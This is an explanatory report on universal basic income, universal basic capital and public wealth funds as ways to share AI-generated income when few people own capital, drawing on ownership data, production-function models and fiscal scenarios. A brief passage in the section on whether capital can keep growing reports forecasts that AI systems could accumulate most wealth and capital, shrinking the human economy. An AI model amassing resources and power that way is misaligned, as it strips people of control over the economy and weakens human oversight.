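# Universal basic income and the distribution of AI-generated wealth when few people own the capital

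## Who owns productive capital, and what is proposed

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Its supporters long argued for it mainly as a remedy for poverty. Many now also see it as a way to share the income from artificial intelligence if machines do most of the work and few people own them. Other schemes with the same aim include public investment funds, free services and shares for every citizen. The schemes differ in what people receive, who pays and who controls the machines.

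### Income from work and income from ownership

Households receive income by working and by owning things that earn money. Capital is everything productive that people can own apart from their own labour, such as machines, chips, robots, buildings, land, software and the firms that hold them. The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to people for working, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to owners. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts the historical range of the capital share in rich countries at 20 to 40%. The share has recently reached 44% in American business outside farming, though it is lower and has changed less in the US economy as a whole.

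Labour is spread fairly evenly because, although skills differ, each person has only one brain and can't accumulate more or bequeath them. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that owners of capital can accumulate it without limit and bequeath it. Concentrated ownership affects the distribution of income only if the thing owned earns a lot of income. Trammell gives the example of two private firms that produce 60 to 80% of America's carrots but add very little to the country's income inequality. Ownership of capital would matter far more if capital's share of income rose towards 100%, as many economists expect if AI becomes a full substitute for human labour.

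Transformative AI is AI that, together with robotics, can do essentially all economically valuable work. Some writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Growiec and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires machines to do every such task better than people. Trammell uses a looser one, which requires only that each good or service have a close machine-made substitute and that capital be abundant. People might still work in that world, possibly for high wages. Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from assisting workers to doing most work. A fast takeoff lasts months or a few years, and a slow one lasts decades.

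### Who owns what in the United States

Economists usually measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). It equals the average difference in holdings between all possible pairs of people, divided by twice the average holding. If 10% of people owned everything, split equally among them, the coefficient would be 0.9.

Trammell puts the American coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and "well over 0.9" for shares in public companies. Growiec and colleagues took the same numbers from Trammell's essay, so they add no independent support.

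The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes newer data every quarter. According to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, staff divide national totals for household assets and debts among groups of households, using a detailed survey of families that the Fed runs every three years. They interpolate between surveys and forecast after the latest one. The table below shows the results for the second quarter of 2026. The wealth column comes from Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*. The stock column comes from International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) and, for the 50th to 90th percentiles, from the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. The stock figure for the next 9% is the total minus the other groups' figures.

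| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of net worth | Share of corporate equities and mutual funds |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | about 37% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 11.4% |
| Bottom 50% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The top 1% are about 1.4 million households with at least $12 million each, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*. The bottom half are 67.7 million households with less than $264,000 each.

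The 0.6% is the least reliable number in the table. In June, the Federal Reserve series for the bottom half stood at 1.1% for the first quarter of 2026, which is also very small. The bottom half is unlikely to have lost nearly half of its stock in three months, so the difference more likely reflects a revision of the estimates.

These shares also allow a check on Trammell's coefficients. If every household within a group held the same amount, the wealth column would give a Gini coefficient of 0.75. Households within a group actually hold very different amounts, which raises the coefficient, so on the Fed's data the true figure for wealth must be higher than 0.75. Trammell originally cited 0.83, from a report by the bank UBS, but replaced it after the report went offline, suspecting an error. The original figure may have been closer to the true one than its replacement.

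For stocks, the same calculation gives about 0.88. Trammell used ownership shares for 2023, when the top 1% held 54%, and got 0.9, then inferred that the true value is higher because holdings within the top 1% are very unequal. That inference is sound, but nobody appears to have measured the coefficient directly. The Federal Reserve's category is also broader than the stock market because it includes privately held corporations, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts* page.

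Trammell's claim that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own, fits the Fed's latest family survey less well. Money Talks News' *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too* reports that the median net worth of the bottom quarter of households was $1,700 in 2025, down from $3,800 in 2022. Because that median is positive, at most about an eighth of all households can have zero or negative net worth. Counting individuals instead of households might explain part of the gap. The correction hardly matters for concerns about lost wages, since $1,700 is about a week of the median family's income.

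In 2022, 42% of families owned no stocks, even through a retirement account, and Trammell described that share as falling. By 2025 it had risen to 44%, based on the participation rates in ConsumerAffairs' *Incomes are up, but debt payments are squeezing more households*. Among families that did own stocks, the median holding grew by 36%, to $77,400.

The kind of asset matters too. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell argues that a cheap house is worse placed than almost any other asset to gain from automation, because it contributes nothing to making or running computers and robots. Richer households hold stocks. In The Straits Times' *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind*, University of Mannheim economist Moritz Kuhn describes American inequality as a race between the housing market and the stock market.

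Stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the height of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The top 1%'s share of all stocks has moved much less steadily. In the Federal Reserve series, it was 42.7% in 1989, when the data begin, 39.3% in 2001, and 52.4% in 2019, which is above today's level. So the recent jump in the wealth of the top 1% comes mostly from rising prices for shares they already held, and a crash would undo some of it. Emmanuel Saez, an economist at Berkeley, gives The Spokesman-Review the same explanation for the jump.

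Young private companies have the narrowest ownership. Trammell reports that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and complains that ordinary savers cannot buy directly into xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, through a retirement account. That example is out of date, because SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, listed on the stock market in 2026. The listing also made Musk the first trillionaire, so opening a company to small investors does not by itself spread its ownership very widely.

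### Four outcomes to prevent

People who want to share the income from AI have different worries, and a scheme can address one without addressing the others.

The most obvious fear is destitution. If wages disappear, people with few savings cannot pay for food or rent. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rightly distinguish this from rising inequality, since destitution depends on what people can buy, regardless of what their neighbours own. A payment large enough to live on would end destitution, however rich the owners of capital became.

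Relative inequality could become extreme without anyone going hungry. Many well-paid jobs might survive even as the capital share rose and owners became far richer than everyone else. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell offers 0.95 as an illustration of where the income Gini might settle after full automation, even if everyone had the same saving rate, return and tax rate and suffered no losses. Scholars disagree about whether such a gap is bad in itself. Lane Kenworthy, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, argues in The Straits Times that societies are more likely to improve health, opportunity and democracy by pursuing them directly than by reducing inequality. Anyone who agrees with him will judge a scheme mainly by the minimum standard of living it guarantees.

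Today, heirs squander fortunes, and people who start with nothing can build new ones from wages or by founding firms. Trammell expects both of these checks on inequality to weaken. Once AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, the owners of those systems will collect the gains from new firms. A family that spends its capital will have no wages from which to rebuild it, and trusts can keep heirs from spending it. Those who save most will then pull steadily further ahead. Giving everyone an equal block of shares once would narrow the gap at first, but the gap would widen again if people could sell their shares and saved at different rates.

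The last fear is that once robots did the work, and perhaps the policing, owners or a ruling group could cut off the payment, and nobody would have the means to defend it. Workers can strike, and governments have needed their labour, taxes and military service. Trammell and Ho set out the argument that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed skilled workers, who could also organise. They think the fear may be too fatalistic, since developed countries already make large transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour has little market value. The example is encouraging but limited, because many elderly people once worked, most people expect to grow old, and all these recipients live among workers whose labour the economy still needs.

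Public ownership of all capital could end both destitution and private dynasties, but it would give whoever ran the state control of the whole economy.

### The main schemes and where they came from

Trammell and Ho sort the proposals by how much control over capital they give to citizens. Under UBI, the government sends everyone cash and leaves ownership as it is. Growiec and colleagues note that no country has yet adopted a permanent UBI. Universal basic services would give everyone free access to necessities, including food and housing, which even the Nordic welfare states do not provide to all. A public, or sovereign, wealth fund is a pool of government-owned investments. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps pay for public services. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives each person income-producing assets in their own name, such as shares in an index fund or in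 AI companies. Growiec and colleagues add that people should not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again.

The idea of paying everyone a return on common wealth, a social dividend, is much older than computers. Thomas Paine argued in his pamphlet *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that private ownership of land had deprived most people of a natural inheritance. As compensation, he proposed a national fund, financed by a charge on estates at death, that would pay everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. The British economist James Meade took up the social dividend in the 1930s, and by 1964 he was worried that automation would enrich a small class of owners and depress wages. He later proposed that the state should own a large part of the country's company shares, leave management to others, and pay the returns to citizens.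 John Roemer's 1994 design for a market-socialist economy, in which citizens hold coupons and mutual funds, comes close to what Growiec and colleagues now call UBC. In the AI debate, the best-known endorsements have been for the cash version, UBI. Trammell and Ho list Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among its supporters.

### The order of decisions

A designer has to check first whether income really is moving from workers to owners, because a scheme that assumes nearly all income goes to capital would be far too large if human labour stayed scarce. The next step is to estimate how fast the shift will happen, since a fund that needs thirty years to grow would be little help in a takeoff that lasts three. The designer can then choose what people receive (cash, services, shares or computing power), how much of it, and by what rule it grows. These choices have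 to be made before the designer can work out how much money the scheme needs and whether taxes, a public stake in AI companies or the companies' own pledges could supply it. The remaining decisions are about how to protect the scheme from a later government that cuts the payment, from owners strong enough to stop it, and from capital flight, the movement of investment or reported profit to places with lower taxes. Countries that own little AI have a harder problem, since much of the income they would want to share arises abroad. Concerns about these later stages can also change the earlier choices. For example, a designer who expects owners to capture the state has a reason to give people shares instead of cash from the start.

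## Working out whether automation will concentrate income

Income will move from workers to owners if machines can replace people easily across the whole economy and owners keep adding machines. If every new machine still needs an operator, extra machines mostly push up wages. Economists disagree about which of these outcomes AI will bring.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how easily capital replaces labour. When wages rise 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 2% more machinery per worker if σ is 2, but only about 0.5% more if σ is 0.5.

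The standard way to build this number into a model is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. If owners and workers each earn what the last unit of capital or labour adds to output, then:

capital share ÷ labour share = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^ρ

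More capital per worker raises the capital share when σ is above one (so ρ is positive), lowers it when σ is below one (so ρ is negative), and leaves it unchanged when σ is exactly one.

Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, so the ratio of its share to labour's is 0.5. The capital stock then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and the ratio falls to 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.005, a capital share of about 0.5%. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, and the ratio rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5, a capital share of about 83%.

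| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Total output | Total wages | Total income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | × 1.5 | × 2.2 | × 0.02 |
| 1 | 33% | × 4.6 | × 4.6 | × 4.6 |
| 2 | 83% | × 16 | × 4 | × 40 |

At the low elasticity, owners have a hundred times as many machines but earn 98% less. Trammell compares them to the owners of oases in a desert, who dig new wells until water is so cheap that they earn less in total than before. At the high elasticity, wages quadruple even though labour's share of income falls from two thirds to one sixth.

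### Why Piketty was probably wrong about the past

Trammell and Patel built their December 2025 essay around this number. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The rich save a larger share of their income, and they earn higher returns because they can hire better managers and have access to more investments. Piketty showed, for example, that the American universities with the largest endowments earned the best returns between 1980 and 2010.

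For that process to concentrate income without limit, the elasticity must be above one, and Trammell gives several reasons to think it has been lower. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. If robots could do the same work as people, then in an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots, making the robots 1% more efficient would pay ten times as well as making the workers 1% more efficient. Growth in the richest countries has also been roughly steady for centuries, but if substitution were easy, each advance in technology would have permanently raised the growth rate.

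Piketty's evidence was that Britain and France had unusually little capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century, and that the capital share dipped. If the elasticity were low, the share should have risen. But both governments regulated capital heavily in those years, and the economist Matthew Rognlie found the opposite pattern when he left out housing and adjusted for depreciation and prices. This single episode is ambiguous and only weakly supports the claim, which much other evidence contradicts.

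### What full automation would change

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor has been low because machines needed people. Once robots can run factories, repair themselves and build more robots, an extra machine can produce without an extra worker. Trammell argues that capital will then keep earning as it accumulates, and its share of income will approach 100%. The historical estimates can't confirm or refute this, because they all come from economies in which machines needed operators.

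Full automation would also remove a long-standing check on inequality. In the past, when the rich saved more, their saving lowered the return on capital and raised wages. Without that effect, the fortune of a family that lives off its capital grows at the rate of return multiplied by the fraction of income it saves. Suppose two families both earn 20% a year on their capital. If one saves everything and the other saves three quarters, their fortunes grow at 20% and 15%. If the first family starts out 10 times richer, after 50 years it is 10 × (1.20/1.15)^50, or about 84, times richer. The ratio keeps doubling roughly every 16 years.

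Unequal returns have the same effect as unequal saving. Large investors, for example, can earn higher returns on private companies that are closed to everyone else. AI might narrow the gap in returns by making private firms easier to value or by pooling small savings, but Trammell doubts that the gap would vanish.

Wealth would become unequal even if everyone saved at the same rate and had equal access to investments, because people take different risks. The Kelly rule sizes investments to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and some people roughly follow this rule, the probability that those people will own almost all the wealth approaches 100% over time.

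### Owners of hardware and owners of software

Capital includes both data centres and the AI models that run in them, and their owners may fare very differently. Growiec and colleagues separate the two with a two-level production function. At the top level, output requires physical capital, including chips and robots, and cognitive work. These are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one, because neither machines nor instructions can produce anything alone. At the lower level, people and AI software supply the cognitive work, and the paper's three cases differ in how well software can replace people.

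If AI remains a tool, people are still essential to every task. Software becomes plentiful while human thinking stays scarce, so the share of income going to AI rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Workers and owners of physical capital divide the rest, much as they do now. Under partial automation, AI performs some essential tasks alone, and workers crowd into the others. AI's share may rise further and stay high for longer, but the tasks that workers still do eventually limit the output of the whole economy, and the people who do them earn well.

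Under full automation, people are no longer essential to any task. AI companies can copy software almost instantly onto every available chip, but each chip and robot has to be built. Physical capital therefore becomes the scarce input, and its share of income tends to 100% while the shares of human work and AI software tend to zero. For example, suppose the elasticity of substitution between hardware and cognitive work is 0.5, and hardware initially receives 40% of income and cognitive work 60%. If cognitive work then grows a hundredfold relative to hardware, its share drops to about 1.5%. Unless a government intervenes, income eventually becomes as unequal as the ownership of physical capital.

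This result holds only if software keeps growing faster than hardware. But Growiec and colleagues assume as a baseline that physical capital and cognitive work grow at the same rate in the long run. Their formula would then give cognitive work a constant share of income, and under full automation AI would do nearly all of that work. They also say little about market power. A few AI companies with no close rivals could charge far more for their software than it costs to copy, and some of them own data centres too.

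The history of railways gives some support to their conclusion. Trammell notes that most of the gains went to people who could now ship goods cheaply, and relatively little to the railways' owners and engineers. The income share of AI software might still rise sharply before hardware becomes the bottleneck, so the owners of AI models could collect a great deal in the meantime. A scheme funded only by their profits might raise enough money for some years and then run short.

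### Tasks that still need people

Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the most detailed case for a lasting human share of income in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat production as a long list of tasks, all essential. A machine can completely replace a person within a task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3, so plenty of one barely makes up for a lack of another. They call the scarce tasks weak links.

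One of their calculations shows how strong this effect can be. If machines performed some tasks without limit and at no cost, output would grow by a factor of [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is those tasks' share of the economy's costs today. Unlimited free software, now about 2% of GDP, would add less than 1% to output. Unlimited free cognitive labour, which they put at a third of GDP, would add less than 20%. As an example of the problem, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

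Past automation is consistent with this. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while the capital share rose only from 35% to 42%. They got the task figures by asking ChatGPT to rate long lists of tasks, a method they call "heroic". Even if those figures are far off, machines took over a lot of work without most of the income going to capital.

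In the model, the long-run capital share depends almost entirely on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If 3% of tasks always need a person, the capital share eventually falls to zero, because machine work becomes nearly free and the income goes to the people doing the remaining tasks. If machines can do every task, the capital share rises to 100%. If the set of tasks that need a person keeps shrinking but never quite runs out, the capital share settles at about 36%.

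A designer couldn't tell these futures apart by watching economic growth. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines improve at the pace of American business since 1950, growth follows nearly the same path in all three cases for the next 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above the existing trend. When they assume that all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030, and output in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. They regard the two versions as extremes, but the fast one starts with machines taking over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, and AI could exceed that rate.

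Economists have proposed several candidates for the last tasks left to people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues for physical work, since seeing, moving and handling things can take far more computing power than mathematics does. Essential physical tasks could stay with people for a long time, but they would stay forever only if computing power stopped growing or if no amount of it could automate them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead argues that the bottleneck is verification. AI agents can produce work faster than people can verify it, and unverified work may look valuable while doing damage. This bottleneck protects human income only as long as AI can't verify work reliably itself.

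People may also want some services from other people, however capable machines become. Trammell replies that human waiters and violinists could keep their jobs even as labour's share of income vanished. This would happen if customers found the machine version a close enough substitute that they didn't spend a growing share of their income on the human one.

Suppose output grows a hundredfold with the same number of workers and labour keeps its share of income. Wages then rise a hundredfold, and an evening with a human waiter costs about a hundred times as much in real terms as it does now. The average customer, also a hundred times richer, could afford it, but the robot restaurant next door would be very cheap. For labour to keep its share, spending on human labour across the whole economy would have to grow as fast as total income. We can infer little about what people would choose at those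 prices from their taste for human service today.

### Whether capital can keep growing

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may make it easy to substitute capital for labour and raise the capital share. He objects to the final step, from a rising share to one of 100%. He argues that labour's share can reach zero only if machines become perfect substitutes for people, which makes labour worthless, or if capital grows forever.

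If a robot can replace a worker one for one, the worker can still earn what it would cost to use the robot. Labour's share therefore vanishes only when robots vastly outnumber people, so he is wrong about perfect substitutes. Capital has to keep growing in that case as well, which makes his other point more important. Owners will add machines only while the return covers depreciation plus the 3 to 5% a year that savers want in return for delaying spending. If the return drops below that level, capital stops growing, and its share of income might settle at 60 or 70%.

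We can test this with the production function from earlier in the section. With an elasticity of 2, a starting capital share of one third, and capital worth 2.5 years of output (the ratio Jones and Tonetti use), capital earns about 13% a year before depreciation. As machines accumulate, the return falls towards a floor of about 4.4%. If machines lose 5% of their value a year and savers want 3%, growth stops when the return reaches 8%. By then the capital stock has grown about sixfold and the capital share is 56%.

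If better technology doubles what every machine can do, the floor rises to 8.9%, which is above the hurdle, and capital never stops growing. So Albrecht is right that the share could settle well short of 100%, but a fairly modest improvement in machines would change the result.

He adds that fast progress makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, investors need a return of about 33%. But hardware becomes obsolete because newer hardware does more for the same money. As long as that continues, each dollar of investment buys more productive capacity than the last, and its return will eventually exceed any fixed requirement. If progress stops, so does obsolescence. Scarce land or energy would be a firmer limit and might halt the growth of capital, but the income could go to whoever owned the land and energy.

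The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks Albrecht has missed the point. He sees little sense in asking how readily machines substitute for labour if they have already replaced it entirely. He writes that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises by basic maths. That is a fair reply about full automation, but Albrecht is mainly concerned with the decades before it, when workers still earn wages and, he argues, a tax on capital could reduce those wages.

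Mowshowitz is much more sceptical of the premises. Trammell and Patel assume that people still own the capital, that they can make sensible decisions about it, and that everyone respects property rights indefinitely. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to end up with most of the wealth if the law lets them own any. Growiec and colleagues describe a similar outcome, in which AI systems accumulate capital and the human economy shrinks to a negligible part of the whole economy. Inequality among people might even decline, but there would be very little human-owned capital left to share.

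Whether capital's share of income reaches 80% or 100% matters less for inequality than the argument over it suggests. Trammell argues that if all income came from capital and everyone earned the same return, America's Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to 0.75, the same as for wealth. If households kept their ranking, the coefficient would rise roughly in a straight line as capital's share grew, reaching about 0.65 at a share of 80%, which is above South Africa's record of 0.63.

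### Wages after automation

Wages can be high even when labour's share of income is near zero. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, gives the clearest explanation in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts, which need not. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, while some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

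Workers still earn something, because each one saves computing power that the economy could use elsewhere. If it would take $30 an hour of compute to replace a nurse, her wage can be as high as $30 but no higher. Supplementary work that only people do has the same ceiling, since employers would automate it if wages went above the cost of the compute. Restrepo adds up the compute needed to replace all workers and shows that labour's share of income can't exceed:

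human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute)

If the workforce is equivalent to 100 units of compute and machines also supply 100, labour gets at most half of all income. If machines supply 9,900 units instead, labour gets at most 1%, even if no worker has taken a pay cut.

Restrepo expects labour's share of income to plummet, since machines could one day have vastly more computing power than all human brains combined. He estimates that a single brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, so 8 billion brains perform between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10^22, 800 to 800,000 times less. If capacity doubled every six months, the pace that Growiec and colleagues cite for frontier AI models, it would match the brains in five to ten years. Even then, labour's share could be as high as 50%,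 assuming that AI used computing power as efficiently as brains do.

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up below their level before AI. Suppose some workers left to set up a zone without AI and produced things the old way. If they could make more there than they earned outside, the wider economy would have been wasting their labour, which competitive markets rule out. In a version of the model where AI also does research, his equations imply that wages keep rising. Labour's share of income could still shrink towards zero, because with suitable numbers compute might grow by 30% a year, wages by 10% and output by 40%.

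The proof has a large gap, which he partly acknowledges, because it assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers in a real AI-free zone would also need land, energy, buildings and machines, and they would have to outbid the automated economy for them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a gloomier result by modelling a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their model, wages may rise forever if there is no limit to how complex human tasks can get and enough of them are very complex, but wages collapse if there is a limit and machines reach it. Wages can also fall earlier if automation pushes people out of their tasks faster than new capital creates demand for their labour elsewhere.

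Some workers can also lose heavily even if total wages hold up. People whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn large premiums, but once AI can do every task that uses a particular skill, pay for that skill falls to the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. Restrepo expects the adjustment to be gradual if computing power is the main constraint. If algorithms are the constraint, each breakthrough could suddenly cut some people's wages.

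Poor people could still become much richer in absolute terms while falling further behind. In the two-family example, the family whose fortune grows at 15% a year is over 1,000 times richer after 50 years than when it started. Mowshowitz says he would happily take 1,000 times his present wealth, plus an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. His main worry about inequality is that the very rich can turn money into political power.

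But that kind of growth only helps people who have something to invest and can afford to leave it alone. A household with $1,700 in savings would earn $255 a year at 15%. If its wages disappeared, it would have to spend the $1,700 on food and rent long before compounding could help. Mowshowitz agrees that people without capital or valuable labour will die unless someone supports them, and he expects a very small tax would pay for that support in such a rich world.

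## Matching the plan to the speed of takeoff

A government needs time to notice a problem, agree on a response and pass a law. Suppose that takes four years. If output doubles every 25 years, the economy grows by about 12% in the meantime, and the law still roughly suits it. If output doubles every year, the economy grows sixteenfold. A payment that legislators fixed in dollars at the start would shrink to a sixteenth of its original share of output by the time anyone received it.

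### What depends on speed

Most governments rely heavily on taxing wages. If labour's share of all income falls from 60% to 45%, a wage tax that raised 10% of GDP will raise only 7.5%. If that fall takes decades, legislators can replace the lost revenue gradually, and the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect much of the replacement to come from taxes on consumption. If it takes three years, revenue will fall short before most tax reforms could start.

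Slow change also gives workers time to become owners. Someone who invests 10% of a steady wage every year at a real return of 5% has about 6.6 years' wages after 30 years, which bring in about a third of the wage each year. After three years, the same saver has less than four months' wages, which bring in under 2% of the wage.

Waiting makes ownership more expensive for the state too. Investors buy shares in AI companies for the profits they expect, so prices rise before the profits arrive. With $100 billion, a government can buy a tenth of a company worth $1 trillion, but only a fiftieth once the company is worth $5 trillion. If it buys at the higher price, it can still earn an ordinary return, but earlier owners will already have gained the windfall. Fast growth also makes capital flight easier, since owners can move production abroad by building their new data centres there.

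The plan should match how fast firms adopt AI, since adoption may lag well behind what AI can do. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Jack Clark, cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to become extremely capable but to spread through the economy more slowly.

### Four gradual scenarios for the US budget

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how gradual change would affect the American federal budget. They started from the Congressional Budget Office's projections for the next 30 years, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP to 175%. Productivity (the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital) grows 1.1% a year in those projections. They then added four scenarios for AI's effects, without assigning probabilities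 to them.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fewer workers | Who gets the extra income | Extra GDP after 30 years | Federal debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared gains | 0.5 points | none | everyone, in proportion to income | 16% | 136% of GDP |
| 2. Unequal gains | 0.5 points | none | workers and owners in the top fifth | 16% | 126% of GDP |
| 3. Jobs lost, new jobs appear | 0.5 points | 2% | workers and owners in the top fifth | 16% | 126% of GDP |
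| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | owners of capital in the top fifth | 35% | 126% of GDP |

The third scenario puts about 3 million people out of work at any one time. By comparison, competition from China cost the United States 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. The fourth scenario would eventually leave about 10 million people without work.

Debt rises in all four scenarios, and the improvement on the official projection is less certain than it looks. The first scenario puts debt 39 points below that projection, but 30 of those points come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Pensions of people who have already retired, for example, rise only with prices. Outside the largest benefit programmes, Congress has usually kept spending roughly stable relative to GDP, so part of that saving may never happen.

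The fourth scenario has twice the extra growth of the second, yet debt ends up at the same level because all the extra income goes to capital. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects 15% of that income, compared with the 25.9% average rate for households in the top fifth. They get 15% by assuming that half the income comes from new investments, taxed at about 10%, and half from existing assets and unusually high profits, taxed at about 28%, then subtracting some for evasion. If workers in the top fifth shared the gains, debt would fall to 81% of GDP. Today's tax system would therefore collect relatively little in the scenario where the most people would need support.

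### Faster paths

Even the fourth scenario is a slow takeoff. Korinek and Suh simulated two much faster ones, in which machines take over every task within 20 years or within five. In the 20-year version, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year version, they collapse after about three years, before a law that takes four years could come into effect. The model's parameters imply a final wage about 64% below the starting wage.

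Speed matters even if machines never take over every task, because wages keep rising only if investment keeps pace with automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until machines are taking over 9% of the remaining human tasks each year, at which point wages grow 18% a year. Above that rate of automation, investment can't keep up and wage growth slows. If machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, wages collapse. These thresholds depend on how much people save and how productive capital is, so they are illustrations of the mechanism rather than forecasts.

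In another of their simulations, AI automates many tasks at once and then slows down. Wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up. People would need a lot of support for several years, and much less afterwards. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes from the differences between these simulations that policy should adapt as the evidence comes in.

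*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) covers only the period to 2030. Korinek, Jones and colleagues wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company with an obvious interest in the subject. They multiply the share of work that AI can affect by the share of that work for which people use it. The result is 1.4% of all work in mid-2026 (14% × 10%) and 4%, 12% or 30% by 2030, depending on the scenario.

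| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total wages, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

By 2030 the extreme scenario adds nearly as much to output as Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario does in 30 years. Total wages are still about what they would have been without AI, because labour's share falls by a quarter while output rises by a third. Wages would therefore remain a usable tax base in 2030, although capital owners would receive all the extra output.

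The losses fall on cognitive workers, meaning people in management, professional, sales and office jobs. Their total pay drops by 31%. Wages in other jobs rise by 34%, partly because the model leaves out advances in robotics. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would cover the cognitive workers' losses and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off.

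A slower takeoff can be harder to pay for than a faster one. Suppose AI spreads as in the substantial scenario but displaces workers as thoroughly as in the extreme one, and the supply of capital responds slowly. GDP in 2030 is then only 7.2% higher than without AI, and total wages are lower. Protecting cognitive workers' incomes would take 84% of the GDP gain.

### The indicators in late 2026

The three Anthropic Institute scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the data for 2026 can't show which path the economy is on. The small effects so far are consistent with either a modest change or the very beginning of an extreme one.

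Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, gives the official labour share for American business outside farming as 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Korinek and colleagues start from a conventional figure of 60%, which uses a different definition. A law that took effect when "the labour share" fell below 55% would already be in force under the first measure, but under the second it would take effect only after a shift larger than the one in the substantial scenario.

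Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). But 178,000 people left the workforce that month, and employers cut 6,000 jobs, though economists had expected them to add 90,000. The Labor Department also lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs. Hourly pay had risen 3% in a year, less than the 3.8% inflation rate for October reported in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

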